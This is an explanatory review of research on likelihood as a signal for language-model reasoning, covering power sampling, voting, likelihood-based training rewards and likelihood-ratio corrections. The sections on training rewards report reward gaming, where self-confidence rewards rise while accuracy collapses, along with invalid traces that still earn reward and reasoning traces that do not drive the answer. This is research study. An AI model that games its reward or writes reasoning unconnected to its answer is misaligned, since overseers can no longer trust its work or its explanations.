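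Tomihari and Sato's results also suggest that choosing the likeliest of a few responses can work as well as power sampling. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a single response from power sampling was correct 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the likeliest of four low-temperature responses by average log-probability. Generating those four should also take fewer tokens. However, Ji and colleagues scored only 68.4% with the same model and benchmark when they chose the likeliest of 32 responses. How researchers sample and score the candidates therefore seems to matter more than how many they have.

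Power sampling also improves accuracy less after reinforcement learning. On a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B trained with GRPO, Ji and colleagues' method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2% to 50.2%. Gains were larger on a 32-billion-parameter base model, so the benefit is not limited to very small models. None of these studies tests the leading models of 2026, which have had extensive post-training.

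### Voting after sharpening

Sharpening can make a majority vote less accurate even if it makes individual responses more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics and physics. They drew eight responses per problem and compared an equal vote with one weighted to imitate sharpening with an exponent of 4. Programs have no short final answer to count, so for those they used a similarity-based method instead of a direct vote.

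The weighted version did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was 18.5 percentage points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nemotron-4B on competition mathematics, where the model's accuracy with a single response was 21.5%. The two improvements were on programming, and both were under two points.

In the worked example, voting fails at an exponent of 4 because the correct paths lose probability. Yang and colleagues observed a subtler failure. In one setting, the typical share of correct responses rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but its margin over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. If those figures are averages across problems, the strongest wrong answer's share rose from about 0.30 to 0.54. Scattered wrong answers do little harm in a vote, since each gets few votes. Sharpening removed these scattered answers but gave most of their probability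 to a single wrong answer.

The experiment is a harsh test of power sampling because it reweights eight ordinary responses instead of drawing new ones. Ordinary sampling already draws responses in proportion to their likelihood, so imitating an exponent of 4 means weighting each response by its likelihood cubed. These weights are even more uneven than raw likelihoods, which already made PaLM-540B's weighted vote almost the same as picking the likeliest response. Picking the likeliest response favours short ones, which may be why Nemotron did worse with eight responses than with one.

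Yang and colleagues checked whether weighting can imitate repeated sampling, and the two methods chose the same answer on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But they weighted the outputs of a Power-SMC run in that check, not eight ordinary responses. The results are therefore good evidence against using strong likelihood weights in a small vote, but weaker evidence about votes among true power samples.

Their remedy is to use each response's rank within its problem instead of its log-probability. A fixed exponent has very different effects on different problems, because responses to one problem may have nearly equal log-probabilities while responses to another differ by dozens. Ranks put every problem on the same scale. If u is the proportion of responses that are no likelier than a given one, its weight is

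exp[1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))²]

before a final adjustment that limits very low weights. The weight rises with rank but stops rising at 0.75, so one extremely likely response cannot dominate. With eight responses, the likeliest counts only about one and a half times as much as the least likely.

This beat an equal vote in five of the nine settings, tied in one and did worse in three. The largest gain was 1.5 points and the largest loss was 1.0. It avoids the damage mainly by staying close to an equal vote, which Taubenfeld and colleagues' tuned weights could also do.

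### A different exponent for each problem

Since the covariance can be positive for one problem and negative for another, no single exponent is best for every problem. Xiao and colleagues tried exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 problems from MATH500. One problem needed an exponent of 16, another reached perfect accuracy at 2, and others did best in between. Using 4 for every problem gave an average accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using the best exponent for each. Using 2 reduced the gap to 13 points. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because each setting had only 16 responses and picking the best of five noisy results overstates the achievable accuracy.

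Their method adjusts the exponent during sampling. It can't calculate the covariance with correctness, because the correct answers aren't available, so it uses agreement instead. Each response's score is the proportion of other responses with the same final answer. The method raises the exponent if responses with more agreement tend to be likelier, and lowers it if they tend to be less likely. The exponent starts at 4. The method draws four responses at a time, up to a total of 12, and takes a majority vote among those drawn at the final exponent.

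The starting exponent can matter. In the worked example, the right and wrong answers are equally common at an exponent of about 2.7. At 4, the wrong answer has 63% of the probability and also comes from the likeliest path, so the method would usually raise the exponent and make the wrong answer even more common. At 2, the most common answer would usually be correct but come from less likely paths, so the method would lower the exponent.

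The method did well on real benchmarks. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at a fixed exponent of 4. But the fixed-exponent figure is for single responses, so part of the gain may come from voting. Ji and colleagues got 78.9% from the same model with a plain majority vote among 16 ordinary responses.

Voting is a less convincing explanation for the result on the GRPO-trained DeepSeek model, where the adaptive method raised MATH500 accuracy from 49.2% to 54.9% but Ji and colleagues found that a plain vote gave no improvement. Xiao and colleagues' main comparison does not include a vote among 12 responses at a fixed exponent, which would show more directly how much the adaptation contributes.

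## Can likelihood serve as a training signal for reasoning?

Likelihood works fairly well as a training signal when it is measured on an answer already known to be correct. Rewarding a model for confidence in its own output often helps at first, but accuracy tends to fall if training continues.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a problem, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with the average for the same problem. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, which requires a program that can recognise a correct answer. Such a program is easy to write when the answer is a whole number but hard when it is a sentence about chemistry, and likelihood rewards do not need one.

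### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Let x be the problem, z the reasoning trace, a the answer the model gives and a* the reference answer. The two rewards are

reference-answer reward = P(a* | x, z)

self-confidence reward = P(a | x, z)

Take the altered bagel problem, in which Olivia has $23 and buys a bag of five bagels at $3 for the whole bag. The correct answer is $20. Suppose a model writes two responses, with these invented probabilities:

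| Response | P(its own answer) | P(reference answer, $20) | Log-probability of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method: 5 × 3 = 15, so $8 is left | 0.97 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Subtracts $3 for the bag, so $20 is left | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The self-confidence reward is 0.07 higher for the wrong response, and the reference-answer reward is 0.89 higher for the right one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with two responses, the one with the higher reward always gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap. The self-confidence reward therefore pushes the model towards $8 as strongly as the reference-answer reward would push it towards $20.

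The terms used in the literature can obscure this difference. *DARL* (2026) describes the reference-answer reward as the model's "intrinsic confidence" in the reference answer. This is accurate, since the model supplies the probability, but the answer comes from outside the model. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, more clearly separates "reference-dependent" rewards from "model-derived" ones.

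### Scoring the reference answer

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced VeriFree. The model writes a trace, the program puts the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability of that answer. If only one string counts as correct, this equals the average reward that the usual method would give after the same trace:

E[reward] = Σ P(a | x, z) × (1 if a = a*, otherwise 0) = P(a* | x, z)

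Suppose a reasoning trace leaves the model with a 30% chance of writing the correct answer. The usual method gives a reward of 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which makes training less noisy. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, VeriFree raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate model to check the answers gave 47.0%.

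The equality no longer holds when a correct answer can take several forms. If the reference answer is 8/5 and a good trace leads the model to write 1.6, VeriFree gives the trace a low reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, concludes that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases and that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly.

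Long answers cause another problem, because one unexpected word can make the product of the token probabilities tiny. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities instead. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When the researchers replaced the average with a likelihood, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

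RLPR also subtracts a baseline. If r is the average probability of the reference answer's tokens after the trace, and r′ is the same average with no trace at all, the reward is

r̂ = r − r′, with negative values set to 0

If the bagel model gives $20 a probability of 0.3 before any reasoning, the right trace gets a reward of 0.6 and the wrong one gets 0. Methods like GRPO only compare responses to the same problem, which all share the same baseline, so subtracting it would change nothing by itself. Any effect must come from setting negative values to 0, which treats all unhelpful traces alike. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

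Yu, Ji and colleagues also had people grade eight responses to each of 50 general problems. The probability reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same problem about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a trained verifier model. In experiments by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, the log-probability of the model's own top tokens scored 52.8% when ranking responses to the same question. The two studies used different problems, but much of the gap between 90% and 52.8% probably arises because the probability reward uses the known answer.

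*NOVER* (2025) uses the perplexity of the reference answer, as calculated by a proxy model, with an extra adjustment for the length of the trace:

score = exp[−(average log-probability of the answer's tokens) / N], where N = 1 + log(number of tokens in the trace)

A lower score is better. The adjustment is meant to reduce a length bias, but it also favours long traces that don't make the answer more likely. If the answer's average log-probability is −2 in both cases, the score is about 1.43 after a trace of 100 tokens and 1.29 after one of 1,000.

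All these methods give one reward to a whole trace. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, reward the log-probability of the reference answer and then divide the credit among the trace's tokens. A token gets more credit if it becomes more likely when the prompt includes the answer:

log P(token | problem and answer) − log P₀(token | problem)

Here P₀ is the model before training. The score is contrastive, meaning it compares two likelihoods of the same text. The method limits the score's effect so that it can't turn a good response's reward into a penalty. For example, if a response's advantage over the group is 0.8 and the strength is set to 0.5, each token's share lies between 0.4 and 1.2.

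Across seven mathematics and science benchmarks, average accuracy was 28.8% before training, 31.5% with right-or-wrong rewards, 31.5% with the likelihood reward alone and 34.0% with the full method. More than half of the full method's 2.5-point gain over the likelihood reward alone comes from AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only four problems out of 40. On four general benchmarks, the likelihood reward alone outperformed right-or-wrong rewards, 36.4% to 34.6%, and dividing the credit added only 0.7 points. A token that states the answer too early could also gain credit, since knowing the answer makes that token more likely.

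### Probability or log-probability?

The most systematic comparison comes from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers (MATH and DeepScaleR) and two datasets with long answers (one of mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, which covers general instructions). The rewards included the reference answer's probability (as in VeriFree), its average token probability (similar to RLPR) and its log-probability, with and without length normalisation. They also tried JEPO, which averages the answer's probability over several traces before taking the logarithm.

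These are the results on short answers, with the model writing its top token at each step:

| Model and benchmark | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuning without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 32.4% | 9.9% |
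| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% | 11.5% |

The choice of reward made little difference here, but it mattered more when the models sampled tokens at their original probabilities. In that setting, Qwen's accuracy on MATH was 55.4% with the right-or-wrong reward, 53.3% with the probability reward and 44.2% with the log-probability reward.

This is because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes. Raising the correct answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to a probability reward but 4.6 to a log-probability reward. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, including wrong ones that sampling may then pick. It also fits the reference answers much better. Qwen's perplexity on MATH answers was 1.55 after log-probability training and 8.25 after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

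With long answers, the plain probability reward failed because the probabilities are too small to learn from. If a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.5 per token, its likelihood is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Raising each token's probability to 0.6 increases the likelihood to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is still practically zero, while the log-probability rises from −139 to −102. On the proofs, Qwen's perplexity stayed at 3.27 with the probability reward and fell to 2.77 with the log-probability reward.

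Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only log-probability rewards performed well in every setting. This slightly overstates their advantage, because average token probability came within 0.03 of log-probability's perplexity on all four combinations of model and long-answer dataset. Performing well on long answers also only meant matching ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no reasoning and gives the same perplexity of 2.77 on proofs. Qwen's traces shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, so log-probability training had practically become fine-tuning without reasoning. The experiment measured how well the models predicted the reference proofs, not whether the models' own proofs were valid.

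The traces probably shrank because, before training, the reference answer tended to be less likely after a longer trace. Penalties that kept the traces long made performance worse. On the short-answer problems, the traces also shrank at first but then grew back. The researchers don't know why reasoning did not help with long answers. Their suggestions include that a model can do some of the reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, and that learning to use long traces takes more training. In its developers' much longer runs, JEPO did eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning.

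### Can an invalid trace earn the reward?

A reference-answer reward measures only how likely the reasoning trace makes the reference answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4, so a trace that does this can make that answer as likely as a valid trace does and earn the same reward.

Log-probability rewards may also teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. Training on a reference-answer reward makes good traces more likely, but it also makes the reference answer more likely after whatever trace the model wrote. Zhou, Liu and colleagues imagine a trace that ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. VeriFree pushes the model only weakly towards 6, because 6 is unlikely after that trace, whereas a log-probability reward pushes at full strength. They did not directly test whether this leads the model to ignore its reasoning.

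In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) applied two measures of whether models use their reasoning traces after training with the usual reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including geometry, counting bits and rotating matrices.

Causal importance is the difference that the trace makes to the model's answer. The researchers cut the trace off after each token k and recorded the probability pₖ that the model then gave to its eventual answer. If p_T is the probability after the complete trace of T tokens, then

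causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score of zero means that the model would have given the answer just as readily without the trace.

A trace is sufficient if another model, GPT-4o-mini, reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. The researchers first removed the answer from the trace so that GPT-4o-mini could not copy it.

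Accuracy improved with training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, with an average accuracy difference of 0.05. On tasks where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning was better by 0.18. So on many of these tasks, the model had learned to answer correctly and to write a trace, but the trace contributed little to the answer.

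Neither measure tests validity. A model can rely heavily on a mistaken step, or write a valid explanation after settling on its answer. The results show only that a correct answer is not good evidence that the trace produced it. The study did not use likelihood rewards, but the same problem should affect VeriFree, because its reward has the same average as the study's when there is one correct string. RLPR's baseline should help a little, because a trace gets no reward if it doesn't make the answer more likely. An invalid trace that does make the answer more likely would still be rewarded.

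Two remedies required fairly few resources. Fine-tuning on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance on eight difficult tasks from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both without lowering accuracy. The gain in sufficiency remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the traces, so the model had not just learned to copy the question.

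### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Self-confidence rewards don't need reference answers, so they could in principle work with any problem. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), uses self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ P)

Here P is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Like Liu, Liu and Ran's confidence measure, the score is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens, but it covers the whole vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens.

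The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems, once with self-certainty and once with GRPO and the correct answers:

| Benchmark | Before training | Self-certainty | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |

These results are impressive for a reward that contains no information about the correct answers, but the gains may come less from better reasoning than from better use of existing abilities. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model that tended to write repetitive text before training, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. That gain is far too large to come from learning arithmetic. The mathematics problems may also have suited the method, since likelihood predicted correctness better on MATH500 than on Zenn and Geiping's other benchmarks.

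He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, kept training for longer. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer, for example, at first did as well as training with the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Five rewards led to different kinds of failure:

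| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Strong preferences among next tokens | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Likelihood | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | A high average over tokens | Repetitive text |
| Negative token entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |

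The very short answers reflect likelihood's usual bias towards brevity. Repetition raises the average likelihood per word because the next word of a phrase is easy to predict once the phrase has repeated a few times.

Self-certainty was among the more stable rewards here, but it can also fail completely. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

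### Why the starting model matters

Training on self-confidence mostly strengthens the answers that a model already prefers. He and colleagues show this for the majority-vote reward. Suppose that training has a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If each round of training reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

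Suppose β is 1 and a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The wrong answer's share rises to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. Rewarding a model's original log-probability under the same penalty similarly produces a power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β.

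The researchers tested this by training the model on 25 problems from MATH500, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only reinforced the answer the model was already most likely to give, whether right or wrong. It changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers improved and then quickly got worse. Mistaken majority answers seem to be a main cause of this collapse, since the majority answers became less accurate before the sharp fall. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong answers, but doing so requires knowing which ones are wrong.

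So a model's majority answers need to be fairly accurate at the start, at least on the problems it trains on. He and colleagues compared seven models and found that those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The Llama-3.1-8B base model failed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by step 200, but in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the share of rewards that matched the correct ones remained above 80%.

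In apparent contrast, *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that self-confidence rewards improved base models but tended to harm instruction-trained models, and attributed this to the base models' greater uncertainty. The two findings may be compatible, because an instruction-trained model could have less to gain from sharpening and still take longer to collapse. But uncertainty alone can't explain He and colleagues' results, since their base models were more uncertain and collapsed sooner.

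Training does not always collapse when the model's initial answers to the training problems are mostly wrong. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and accuracy on other competition problems still improved. They argue that training on so few problems changes the model only slightly, and that the sharpening carries over to problems where the model's preferred answer is right. Training was also stable on random sets of up to 128 problems, but it collapsed on sets of 512 or more.

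### Learning from wrong answers in a familiar style

Familiarity can also help when researchers choose examples for a model to imitate. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on correct solutions by people, right-answer solutions by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, or wrong-answer solutions by that same larger model. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% with the larger model's right-answer solutions, and 40% with its wrong-answer solutions. Training on the wrong-answer solutions also produced better results than training on the human ones on MATH500 and a programming benchmark.

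The advantage of wrong answers over right ones on GSM8K may come from the choice of problems. The larger model got only 594 problems wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so the wrong-answer set contains its harder problems, while the right-answer set is a random sample of the problems it could solve. Each score is also the model's best test result during training, which makes small differences less reliable.

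The researchers suggest two reasons for the advantage over human solutions. One is that many solutions with wrong answers are mostly sound. In samples of ten from each of two models, they found that six and seven, respectively, had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with correct answers from each model, four and two were fundamentally flawed. One of these counted some combinations twice when calculating the number of ways to choose four courses, but still reached the correct total of 9.

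The other reason is style, as the larger model's solutions were more predictable to the small model from the start. When the larger model reworded the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter version's rose from 30% to 37%, which was better than with any other training set. This fits the idea that familiar text is easier to learn from, but perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, and the rewording may also have made the solutions clearer.

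Validity still mattered when the style was the same. On Countdown, a puzzle in which you combine given numbers to reach a target, right-answer solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy to 36% and wrong-answer solutions to only 16%. In another test, the researchers mixed right-answer solutions with deliberately bad ones, which included invented formulas and false lemmas:

| Solutions used to train Gemma-2-2B | Loss at the start of training | Best accuracy on MATH500 |
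|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% deliberately bad | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% deliberately bad | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% deliberately bad | 0.58 | 12% |
| All deliberately bad | 0.59 | 8% |

A lower starting loss means the text is more familiar to the model. The loss was almost the same for the right-answer solutions (0.57) and the entirely bad ones (0.59), but training on the right-answer solutions led to 23% accuracy, compared with 8% for the bad ones. Someone choosing training data by likelihood could therefore find solutions written in a style that suits the model, but could barely tell which ones were valid.

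## Can a likelihood score be corrected for familiarity?

If common wording inflates a likelihood score, it may be possible to estimate the inflation and subtract it. This correction can work very well when the model has the relevant information but the effect of familiar wording obscures it, and it helps much less when the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

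The problem is easiest to see in models that assign likelihoods to images. Researchers had hoped to use these models to detect unusual inputs, assuming that an image unlike the training data would get a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, then used it to score photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN.

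The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The average negative log-probability was 3.46 bits per colour value for the photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical photograph of the kind the model had trained on. A model trained on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to clothing. Two other types of model had the same problem, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.

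The simplicity of the images explains much of this. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, started with images of random noise and averaged larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every stage. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size was below −0.9 across several image sets.

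In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that Glow models trained on very different datasets ranked images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any photograph, and these local regularities dominate the likelihood score. Images of house numbers are smoother than photographs of dogs, so they score well whatever the model was trained on.

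A better fit to the training images doesn't necessarily help. Schirrmeister and colleagues changed Glow's architecture so that it relied less on local patterns. The modified model fitted clothing images worse (4.8 bits per value instead of 2.9), but the chance that it scored a random clothing image above a random digit rose from 15% to 81%. The problem may also depend on the type of data. It seems to be rare in tables, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines this difference.

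*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers another explanation, that the most likely outcomes may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. On this view, an image can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high, so a detector should measure how far its log-probability is from the average.

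Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For continuous data, a likelihood is a density, which changes if you stretch the measurement scale. Uneven stretching can reverse which of two points has the higher density, so even a perfect model's likelihoods can't settle which point is unusual. This objection doesn't apply to text, because a string has an actual probability. It also doesn't apply to the ratio of two models' densities at the same point, since stretching changes both by the same factor.

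### Subtracting a second model's score

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed such a ratio. They treat an image as a background plus an object and train two models. The main model learns from ordinary images. The baseline model learns from copies in which typically 10–20% of the values have been replaced at random, which damages the objects but leaves general features, such as how much of the image is black. The score is

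log P(x) − log P₀(x)

where P is the main model and P₀ the baseline. If background and object are independent, each log-probability is a background term plus an object term. If both models also predict the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the object terms remain.

The likelihood ratio raised the chance of ranking a random pair correctly from 8.9% to 99.4% when the training set was clothing and the outliers were digits. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the outliers, the chance rose from 9.5% to 93.0%. The gain was smaller, from 62.6% to 75.5%, when a model trained on DNA from known bacteria was used to detect DNA from classes discovered later. Likelihood in that test depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C.

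Schirrmeister and colleagues compared three baselines for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Two were models trained on a broad collection of 80 million small images, and the third was the size of the image as a compressed PNG file. CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to CIFAR-10's but of other kinds of object, and LSUN contains scenes.

| Outliers | Likelihood alone | Minus PNG baseline | Minus broad Glow model | Minus broad PixelCNN++ model |
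|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.8% | 75.4% | 93.9% | 16.6% |
| LSUN | 69.3% | 83.6% | 89.2% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 53.4% |

On house numbers, likelihood alone already separated the two sets well, but in the wrong direction. It was right 8.8% of the time, so reversing its ranking would have made it right 91.2% of the time. This makes the large improvement there less surprising. On CIFAR-100, likelihood alone was close to guessing, and even the best baseline helped only modestly. Telling those sets apart requires recognising the objects, and smoothness gives little information about them.

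Serrà and colleagues got a better result on CIFAR-100 with Glow, 73.6%, by subtracting compressed size. But they compared the outliers with images the model had trained on, as Schirrmeister and colleagues point out. In the same test, their score also rated new CIFAR-10 photographs as more unusual than the training images 61.8% of the time, so some of the apparent success probably came from distinguishing seen images from unseen ones. With PixelCNN++, the CIFAR-100 figure was only 53.5%.

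The last column of the table shows that a poorly matched baseline can do harm. PixelCNN++ predicts CIFAR images much better than Glow does, but its advantage is smaller on house numbers. Subtracting its score therefore penalises the CIFAR images most.

A baseline also corrects only for the features it captures. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, used photographs of faces as outliers and changed their brightness. With a baseline trained on blurred images, the ratio was right 94.1% of the time for very dark faces and 0.4% of the time for very bright ones. With a baseline trained on random noise, it was right 1.0% of the time for very dark faces and 87.0% for very bright ones. Choi and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which stayed above 77% throughout. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026),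 more recent methods often examine a model's internal representations instead of relying on likelihood alone.

### When one answer has many names

Text has a similar problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call surface form competition. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A model might strongly favour some kind of bath but give most of that probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" may then have a lower likelihood than "puddle".

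Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises an answer's probability:

score(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | neutral context)

The neutral context is a short phrase such as "the answer is:", without the question. The result is a form of pointwise mutual information, or PMI. With invented probabilities, the correction reverses the ranking:

| Answer | P given the question | P in a neutral context | Ratio | Score |
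|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 |

"Puddle" is four times as likely, but the question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times more likely than usual and "puddle" only twice as likely.

Holtzman and colleagues give an example of how much wording matters. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, making the first roughly 55 times as likely. When they reversed the order and scored "the bar closed" after each reason, its log-probability was about −12 in both cases.

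The correction gave the best or joint-best result on most of the 16 test sets, but it made some results much worse. These are five of the results for the largest GPT-3 model. The second column shows how often the model was right when it chose the most likely answer without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Neutral context only | Likelihood | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
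| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC Easy (easier science) | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA and about 25% on the others. On OpenBookQA, the most familiar option is right much less often than chance, so familiarity is misleading and removing it helps a great deal. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, the most familiar option is right more often than chance, so removing familiarity discards useful evidence. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and that HellaSwag's wrong options tend to be strange in themselves.

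PMI made little difference on BoolQ, a set of difficult yes-or-no questions. Always giving the same answer scored 62.2%, likelihood scored 62.5% and PMI scored 64.0%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute these poor results to the questions needing more reasoning than the models could do.

### Is competition between wordings really the cause?

PMI improves accuracy on many benchmarks, but that doesn't prove it works by removing surface form competition. Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation on COPA, a benchmark of causes and effects, by reversing every question as in the bar example. The model then scores the same string for both options, so different wordings can't compete. If competition were the main problem, ordinary likelihood should do much better on the reversed questions. Averaged over the eight models tested, its accuracy was 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the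 reversed ones, while PMI scored 74.8% on the originals. The test therefore gives only weak support for the explanation, though the reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide a larger benefit.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on how much competition between wordings of the same answer could matter. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if every other string meant "puddle", the total for that answer would be only 0.45, so the prediction couldn't change. In general, competition can't affect the choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

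The researchers then showed six models the answer options in the prompt. When the options were labelled with letters, this moved nearly all the probability onto them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-trained models' predictions. But accuracy did not always improve. Two of the base models were most accurate when the prompt omitted the options, even though they then gave those options the least probability.

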